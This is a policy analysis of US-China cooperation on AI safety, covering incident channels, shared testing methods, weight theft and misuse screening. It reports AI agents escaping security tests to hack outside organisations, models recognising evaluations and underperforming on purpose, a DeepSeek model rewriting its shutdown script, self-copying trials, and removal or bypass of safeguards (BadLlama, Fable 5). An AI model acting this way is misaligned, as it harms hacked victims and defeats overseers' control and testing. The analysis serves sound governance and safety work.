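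In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a US call on the defence line. China's Defence Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for an exchange. American officials had believed the line existed for this kind of event.

The same line had worked in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland also credit unofficial contacts, which had alerted the Pentagon to these fears.

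Beijing probably took the call in 2020 but not in 2023 because it had more to gain from the first one. In 2020 it wanted to know whether an attack was coming, while in 2023 it would mostly have heard complaints about the balloon. An incident warning is more like the 2020 call, because it tells the receiver something it needs to protect itself.

Routine use also seems to matter. Moscow's operators handled test messages every day, so nobody had to decide whether to answer a real one. The US-China defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. That makes every call a political decision. Karson and Koh want the AI channel to carry regular non-emergency messages, but they also want it to be voluntary, and no treaty would generate the traffic that kept the nuclear centres busy. Daily test messages and a monthly exchange of reports on near misses could replace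 that traffic.

Comparisons with past hotlines can't prove much, since nobody can know how many wars those hotlines prevented. *Call me maybe*, a review of hotlines between rival states, found a clear theory of how they should help but little evidence that they do. Washington and Moscow also had a stronger reason to answer than Washington and Beijing do, because each feared a surprise nuclear attack.

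Most of these failures happened because the receiver would not answer, but an AI channel could just as easily fail because the sender does not call, as also happened with the balloon. China did not warn Washington that the balloon had gone astray. It described the craft as a civilian airship blown off course only after the Pentagon had announced that it was tracking the balloon, and by then the explanation sounded like an excuse.

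### An escaped agent

Several accidents in 2026 show what the channel might have to handle. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had left a controlled security test and reached the internet to pursue its test goal, according to a Reuters report carried in FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its three cases about a week after OpenAI's announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during another internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

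Australia is an American ally, but the next agent from an American laboratory's hacking test could get into the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators to report serious network incidents within a few hours, so Beijing may know about the break-in long before the laboratory does. If the laboratory took a week to recognise its own agent, as OpenAI reportedly did, Chinese investigators would spend that week examining an unexplained, skilled intrusion into medical systems that appeared to come from the United States.

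The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask first. The exchange might go like this:

| Time since the break-in | Event | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The hospital group finds the intruder and tells the Cyberspace Administration | China asks whether an American developer has lost control of a system, and gives the time and the source addresses |
| 7 hours | An American duty officer passes the question to the main laboratories | The United States confirms receipt |
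| 20 hours | One laboratory matches the addresses to its test and stops the agent | The United States reports an accident and lists every Chinese address in the agent's records |
| 5 days | The laboratory finds that the agent also entered a university network | The United States sends a correction |
| 6 weeks | The laboratory finishes its investigation | The United States sends a summary, and China confirms that the intrusion has ended |

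Six weeks is realistic for the last row. OpenAI published the results of its investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and two independent firms published reports the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

The exchange could break down at the second row. The duty officer would not know whether the intruder was a laboratory's AI agent or an American intelligence operation, and the intelligence agencies would not say. If the officer denied responsibility for accidents caused by others but stayed silent about espionage, the silence would reveal the operation. The safest rule is to allow only two answers, "this was an accident by one of our developers" or "we have nothing to report". China should not read the second answer as a denial.

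The same incident could happen in reverse, with a Chinese laboratory's agent in an American hospital. The Cyberspace Administration would have to admit a Chinese failure to Washington, and it might first want approval from the party leadership. American officials would be wise to agree in advance on a holding message that a Chinese duty officer could send without seeking approval.

### Secrets, false alarms and cover stories

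A warning can reveal secrets. If an American laboratory reports that its agent got through a Chinese network's defences, Beijing learns something about what American models can do. When China asks about an intrusion, it reveals what its defenders can detect. The report form can leave out the model's design and how the agent got in, and the victim can learn much of the rest from its own computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed their accidents publicly, so a private notice of the same kind would reveal little more. These points do not apply to military and intelligence systems, and neither government is likely to report accidents involving them unless the other side has already noticed.

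False alarms are a more practical worry. Officials who receive several mistaken warnings may stop reading them closely, and a badly worded one could itself cause alarm. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, which he thinks leaves room for one of them to mistake a technical event for an attack. Each message could state how confident the sender is, and the sender could withdraw it later. A mistaken warning about a runaway agent might keep a network team up overnight, but silence about a real one could do much more harm, so the criteria should favour sending a warning.

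An attacker could also use the channel as cover by calling a deliberate intrusion an accident. The receiver does not have to believe the claim, and its timing helps in judging it, because an early report is much stronger evidence of an accident than a late one. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing initially thinks that accident and attack are equally likely. Senders report 60% of real accidents before the victim notices anything, but spies claim an accident that early in only 5% of cases, since a spy who has not been caught has little reason to come forward. After an early report, the probability of an accident is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. Once the victim has found the intruder, 90% of senders with a real accident might admit to it, but 60% of spies might also claim one. The probability then rises only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or 60%.

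A sender that reports late can still gain some credibility by disclosing something a spy would want to keep secret. In the Chengdu example, the laboratory's list might include machines that Chinese investigators had not yet found, and a spy who named those machines would lose access to them. This evidence is good but not conclusive, since a spy agency might sacrifice a few machines to protect more valuable ones.

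Chinese officials may have a deeper objection. Freeman and McFarland report that Beijing tends to see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for American forces to take risks near China. It could object to an AI channel on the same grounds if American laboratories kept testing dangerous agents carelessly and sent a notice after each escape. Naming the laboratory and the cause in every notice would make repeated accidents embarrassing, but it would also give laboratories more reason to hide them, and the channel depends on their honesty. Each government could ease this problem by punishing its own developers for hiding an escape but not for reporting one. The European code already goes partway by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

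## Exchanging methods for testing models

Tests are meant to catch a dangerous model before something goes wrong, while a warning channel helps only afterward. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing, but neither government has specified what it would share. That could be anything from a definition of "serious harm" to a copy of an unreleased model, which would reveal far more.

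### From a test to a decision

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute measured how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could attack computer systems. They published the tasks, the scores and the limits of the exercise in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers had to turn a general worry about hacking into tasks that a computer could grade. One set of tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to build an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, which would let them take over the target. The other task was to attack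 a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

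That one success is hard to interpret. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had let it in, but they noted that their network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way through that had been built in deliberately. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the true rate is 10%, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

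The assessment does not cover the last stage, deciding what to do about the results. If a government barred the release of any model able to complete the attack even once until its safeguards improved, Kimi K3 would fail. It would pass comfortably if the rule applied only to models that succeed more than half the time. Two governments could therefore get identical scores from identical tests and still make opposite decisions.

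Biological risks need a different kind of test, because the main worry is what a person could do with a model's help. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI model, give another group only ordinary resources, and compare how well they do. CAISI published a draft guide to such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November. Uplift studies are slow, and models change in the meantime. In a 2025 experiment, AI models did not make novices better at virus-related laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models had often given wrong advice on points that newer models got right. A reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model from late 2026, but the experiment's design is still useful.

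### What the two sides could hand over

| Item | Usefulness to the other side | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of risk | Modest alone, but nobody can compare results without them | Almost nothing |
| Test procedures: number of attempts, computing budget, grading rules | High, and lasting | Little, if the dangerous details stay out |
| Results for a released model | Moderate, mainly as a check on each other's methods | Little, since anyone with access can test it |
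| Results for an unreleased model | High, if the other side believes them | How advanced the best model is and where it is weak |
| The questions themselves, and tricks for getting past safeguards | High for testers | Possibly weapons knowledge or a way to attack deployed models |
| Access to an unreleased model | Highest | Most of what its developer wants to protect |

Procedures are the best place to start. A low score can mean either that a model is harmless or that its testers gave it too few attempts, poor tools or too little computing time, and an experienced laboratory can explain how to tell the difference. Singer proposes that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. The two sides would not discuss the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge of biology they feed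 into models.

Definitions come a close second, although writing them is dull work and doesn't improve safety by itself. For example, one laboratory might define "serious help" with a weapon as any correct answer that is hard to find online, while another might define it as getting a novice through a whole procedure. The same model could then be rated dangerous in one country's report and safe in the other's.

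Access to models would settle more questions than anything else in the table, but it is the least likely to happen. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, and that Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos to organisations that wanted to strengthen their defences. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access, and they would keep the subject off the Dialogue's agenda.

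Sharing test results for unreleased models is harder. Each government would learn what is coming, but also who is ahead, and the receiver would need some proof of which model the sender had tested. A sensible compromise is to share only whether a model has crossed an agreed threshold, without the score, although if the threshold is high, even this would reveal something about how advanced the sender's models are.

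### Where the official categories match

China's main official reference is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released it on 15 September 2025 with the national computer emergency response team. It has the same overall structure as the 2024 version, but more refined risk classes and principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework is non-binding guidance for companies. The Cyberspace Administration published it in Chinese and English together (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*), so negotiators have an official translation of its terms.

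The framework warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. One of its remedies is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model involves such dual-use knowledge.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, from July 2025, would be more familiar to an American laboratory. It sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the framework calls for developers to suspend work on it or its release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards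 may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

The American government has no single public document comparable to these. Its approach consists of the June executive order, CAISI's drafts and published tests, and the companies' own policies.

| | China's Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | United States, public parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Covered | Covered, with tests | Classified benchmark; some published tests |
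| Weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge | Biological and chemical tests | Classified nuclear tests; draft guide to uplift studies; a chemistry benchmark |
| Loss of control | Covered | Tests for deception, self-copying and uncontrolled AI research | Mostly left to company policies |
| Threshold | Grades of risk, without test scores | Yellow and red lines | Secret for hacking; set by companies otherwise |
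| Legal force | None | None | Taking part is voluntary |

The categories match well enough for an agenda. Hacking and weapons appear in every column, and an official who wanted to discuss loss of control could point to Beijing's own text. The thresholds do not match, and both sides lack numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers' policies and gave each developer less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable standard.

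The two sides should therefore compare tests before they try to agree on thresholds. They could take one category, such as chemistry, and discuss what evidence each would need before calling a model dangerous. They could use DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published in October. *DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) examines whether a model detects harmful intent when the same chemical answer could serve research or an attack. Government specialists helped choose its scope and question types, so it also gives Chinese readers a fair idea of what American officials worry about.

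### What follows from a secret benchmark

The hacking threshold that the NSA sets under the June White House order is secret because publishing it could reveal US capabilities in attack and defence, according to Asia Society. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House announced in August that the whole procedure was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them.

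American testing is most developed for hacking, but American officials cannot tell their Chinese counterparts where they set the threshold or show that they apply it equally to all developers. Beijing may reasonably suspect that the threshold depends on what is useful to the NSA.

One advantage of keeping tests secret is that developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. The answers to public tests tend to end up in training data. China would have the same reason to keep some of its tests private.

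Public tests could partly avoid the problem. Each government could run ExploitBench on its own models, privately work out which score corresponds to its secret threshold, and then discuss the scores with the other government. The correspondence would be only approximate and would become less accurate as developers trained on the test, so the governments would have to replace the test regularly.

Much of the American method is already public. CAISI has issued a draft on running automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and its draft on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A written comment from Shanghai AI Lab would be a way to exchange testing methods without holding a meeting, signing a new agreement or sharing secrets.

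### Testing each other's models

CAISI has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. In April 2026 it tested the company DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes. These are six of the results, as the share of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
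| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (translating software; not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

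p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 22% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, so CAISI put the Chinese lag at about eight months.

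DeepSeek's own report had put V4 roughly level with models only two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matches its rivals on well-known science and mathematics questions but falls well behind on hacking and on the two tests that developers could not study in advance. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had chosen flattering benchmarks or trained heavily for familiar ones. But CAISI's eight-month figure also depends on its decision to weight its five fields equally. If mathematics counted for more and hacking for less, the lag would shrink.

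CAISI took some care to be fair. It fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores, and reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The Kimi K3 estimate is weaker because CAISI inferred the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

The more serious criticism concerns the purpose of the evaluations. NIST traces the first DeepSeek evaluation to Trump's AI Action Plan, which instructs CAISI to study Chinese models along with the state of international competition and foreign influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that evaluation to announce that American AI "dominates". CAISI reportedly stopped publishing in June, but its assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, later appeared on NIST's website. A Chinese reader could conclude that CAISI is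 still allowed to publish assessments of competitors. Even if the scores are accurate, this makes it harder to present an exchange of testing methods as neutral.

Chinese researchers also test American models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published a technical report applying its framework to leading models from both countries. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Meta's Llama model had copied itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. The team had instructed the models to copy themselves, so the experiment measured their ability to do it, not any tendency to escape.

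The United States has more access to Chinese models than China has to American ones. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, CAISI can run them on its own computers with any settings. The best American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. Chinese testers who reach one get the public version, with safeguards on, while CAISI can test American models with the safeguards off. Washington therefore already has much of the kind of access that Beijing would like, so it has less reason to bargain for it. It still lacks access to Chinese models before their release.

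### How several countries test together

The network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises that offer a procedure to copy. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to find out why different laboratories get different results. The second, which Singapore led in 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, although no institute from mainland China took part. Each participant translated the questions into its own language and had people check an AI model's grades. The people and the AI model disagreed often enough that the institutes advised keeping people involved. A third exercise, later that year, tested AI agents, including their ability to hack.

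These exercises were mainly about how to test models, and nobody was trying to pass or fail them. They therefore suit rivals better than the joint test of Kimi K3, in which two allies examined a third country's product.

An American-Chinese version could work as follows:

1. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory choose an open-weight model that both can already download, preferably from a third country such as France.
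2. They agree on a public test, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the grading rules.
3. Each runs the test separately and seals its results before seeing the other's.
4. They compare the scores and look for the cause of any large difference.
5. They publish the corrected procedure.

Exchanging test methods would let each side learn how competent the other's testers are without having to reveal anything about its own best models. A harmless subject would be enough for the first round. If the two laboratories ran the same hacking test on the same model and got 30% and 55%, they would learn, at little risk, that they could not yet rely on each other's results.

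### The case against helping a rival

The United States has shared safety ideas with a rival before. In the early 1960s it began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. They told Soviet contacts about the general idea but kept the designs secret, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech. When China asked for help with similar locks in the 1990s, the United States refused because it feared revealing too much about its warheads.

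Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares several such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that the outcome depends partly on how complex the technology is. Governments can pass on a simple idea in conversation, but sharing a complicated system requires specialists who work closely together and trust each other. By this standard, the advice to give a model more attempts before calling it safe is easy to share, while the skill of running a good red team is harder to pass on and may take years of contact.

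The nuclear precedent also gives a reason for caution, because better safety can lead people to take more risks with the same technology. The locks helped to answer worries in Congress about American weapons stationed with allies in Europe, and so made it easier to keep the weapons there. If each release of a powerful model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and companies make ten releases a year, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. If a new technique halves the danger of each release but gives companies the confidence to make 30 releases a year, the number rises to 0.3.

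This objection has some basis in AI's history. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A Chinese laboratory that learned how to make its models follow instructions more reliably would have a safer and more competitive product. The objection applies less to tests for dangerous abilities, which don't improve a model. An anxious developer might still release a model sooner because of a test result, but might also decide not to release it.

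Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compare areas of safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They consider whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. They find verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation. This supports starting the exchange with procedures and excluding methods that make a model more capable.

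### Models that recognise a test

Any exchange of test results has another weakness, because some models can tell when they are being tested. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese frontier models recognised safety evaluations and changed their answers, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026). The source is a brief news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so its figure of 60% awareness for Kimi may be unreliable. But the general problem is well established, and American models have it too.

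Suppose a model recognises 60% of dangerous test questions as tests and refuses them all, but complies with half of the rest. Testers would record harmful answers to 20% of the questions, but criminals whose requests did not look like tests would get harmful answers 50% of the time. A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, so when test results are exchanged, a finding of danger deserves more belief than a finding of safety.

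The two sides could report each test score with how often the model appeared to recognise the test. They could also compare ways of making tests look like ordinary use. But each side would have to keep its finished scenarios private, because a scenario that a rival's developers have seen may end up in their next model's training data, making that model more likely to recognise it.

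## Misuse by third parties, stolen models and released weights

Bessent said in May 2026 that the purpose of the US-China talks was to stop "nonstate actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Claude Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their weaknesses. Mythos also alarmed Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from the same week.

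A criminal can steal a model's weights, rent the model under a false name, or download one that its developer has released publicly. Both governments want to stop criminals, but each also suspects the other of theft and hacking, so they can share warnings and fixes much more easily than the tools that find the problems.

### Stolen weights and the promise of 2015

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

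Because model files are large, a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from its secure servers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 100 days, which gives staff far longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

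The United States leaves most of the work of protecting AI models from theft to the companies. In China, officials discussed tougher penalties for AI theft with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Coordination would add little to the defences, because neither government will reveal how its laboratories are secured to the government most likely to try to break in. It could help the two governments warn each other quickly after a theft, through the incident channel, and perhaps produce a promise that neither state will steal the other's models.

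Barack Obama and Xi made a similar promise in September 2015, when they renounced the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. These are the main public figures on what followed:

| Period | Finding |
|---|---|
| February 2013 to May 2016 | The security company FireEye saw monthly break-ins by China-based groups fall from about 60 to fewer than 10 |
| Three weeks after the promise | CrowdStrike, another security company, blocked attempts on seven American technology and drug companies, the first of them a day after the promise |
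| September 2015 to June 2016 | FireEye still found 13 China-based groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan |
| December 2018 | US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long campaign against more than 45 technology companies |

The fall in FireEye's count is large, but it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. FireEye also thought that the remaining attacks had become more focused. The promise may have prolonged a decline that had other causes. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits the two presidents had agreed, which Beijing denied.

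A promise not to steal model weights would have to go further than the 2015 text, which ruled out only theft meant to help companies compete and allowed spying for national security. A frontier model is useful to both armies and companies, so a government that stole one could always say it had done so for national security. The new promise would therefore have to cover theft for any purpose, and neither country's intelligence agencies are likely to accept that.

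### Screening customers and DNA orders

American AI laboratories increasingly base what they allow users to do on who those users are. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks on hacking questions. Many Chinese apps, including popular chatbots, require a phone number tied to a national identity card, according to *Claude Mythos*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's collection of Chinese reactions to the model of that name.

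Intermediaries can defeat both systems. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on the copying of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that hide a customer's identity and location. The agencies' complaint is about Chinese AI companies, but a ransomware gang could use the same resellers. Chinese police could close the resellers that serve criminals, and American companies could help by sending the police the account patterns. Closing all the resellers would be less popular in China, because many programmers there like using Claude.

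Governments can also guard against biological weapons outside the model, because a person with good instructions still needs the material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that do this, and Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 regulates dangerous biological research but doesn't specify how a DNA company should check an order. Some companies screen voluntarily. GenScript, which has large operations in both countries, helped found a consortium whose members follow a common screening procedure.

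This is one of the better areas for coordination, because a buyer turned away by a company in Boston can try one in Nanjing. A careful buyer could also order half of a sequence from each, so neither company would see the whole. Companies could warn each other about refused orders, and the two governments could make these warnings legal and routine.

They could also share fixes to the screening software, because a fix protects Americans only if Chinese suppliers install it too. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that screening programs often missed them. The team gave suppliers a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

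### Tracing criminal use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can spot suspicious requests, close the account and pass its records to the police. When the suspect or the records are in the other country, American and Chinese prosecutors can use a legal-assistance agreement from 2000. They also had a faster route for a while after 2015, when the two governments promised timely answers to each other's requests about malicious hacking and set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and its replacement under Trump met once, in 2017.

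Speed matters because companies delete records. Anthropic requires customer data for its model Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A formal request that takes three months would arrive too late. The two police forces could each name an officer who can ask a laboratory to preserve an account's records within a day. Prosecutors could then argue about whether to hand the records over.

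Asking the other government for help would work for fraud and ransomware, which neither government wants, but not when the hackers work for one of the governments. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. An American request for help with that case would have gone to the government accused of sponsoring the hackers.

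### The Claude Mythos episode

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

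Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Mythos to find and repair software flaws before attackers had anything comparable. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The programme later expanded to other countries, but not to China.

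China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, in comments translated by ChinaTalk, quickly pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software. They argued that Chinese security companies would have to find the flaws on their own while Glasswing members repaired theirs. A writer for the Chinese outlet Founder Park joked that Anthropic could now collect "protection money".

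A representative of a Chinese think tank then asked Anthropic for access at a closed Track 2 meeting that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. The request alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which relays a New York Times report. Beijing may well have approved it, but a country whose banks depended on the same software would have had good reason to ask even with no interest in espionage.

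On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of a newer model, Mythos 5, with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. On 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order that barred every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. To comply, it had to switch both models off for everyone.

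Anthropic and the White House gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic said the bypass consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Nolan also relays a report from unnamed sources that a China-linked group had already used the bypass. No public evidence supports this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

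On 26 June the government let a small group of large American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited while Anthropic and the government discussed adding foreign partners. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

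An American company therefore cannot promise China lasting access to a tool like Mythos. It also cannot limit the tool to defence, because a bank's security team can use Mythos to find a flaw and close it, but a spy can use the same finding to break in. Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. China could do the same if it had the model.

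The patches are much easier to share. IDC's analysts overstated China's exclusion, since anyone can download a patch for Linux or FFmpeg once the maintainers publish it. Chinese defenders do lose time, because Glasswing members may know about a flaw weeks before the patch comes out. They also get no help with software that only Chinese companies use, because Glasswing members have little reason to examine it.

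### Flaws in shared software

Publishing a repair lets attackers compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what was wrong, so defenders need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The June 2026 executive order created a clearinghouse where American AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can cooperate on flaws and repairs. Participation is voluntary, as Just Security explains, and China has no role in it.

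China requires a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the state, through the industry ministry, within 48 hours. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software all over the world, and told its American maintainers, as defenders everywhere would want. The ministry later suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly.

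Americans distrust this system because Chinese intelligence may use the reports before anyone fixes the flaws. The United States also keeps some of the flaws its own agencies find for spying, and has a formal procedure for deciding which to disclose.

The two governments could leave those stockpiles alone and still agree on what to do with flaws that AI companies find in open-source software:

1. The finder tells the program's maintainers, wherever they live, and neither government punishes anyone for doing this first.
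2. The maintainers write a repair and choose a release date.
3. On that date, CISA and China's computer emergency response team receive the same notice, with a rating of how urgent the repair is.

The former officials in Kimmel's poll were unusually hopeful about work on open-source flaws. This work needs no access to anyone's model, and a government that hid a flaw would also leave its own banks exposed.

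### Open-weight models

Security against theft and checks on customers can't prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and a developer that discovers a danger after release cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200.

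Protection can depend heavily on the company that runs a model. In a recent Chinese test, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download a model get it without those filters.

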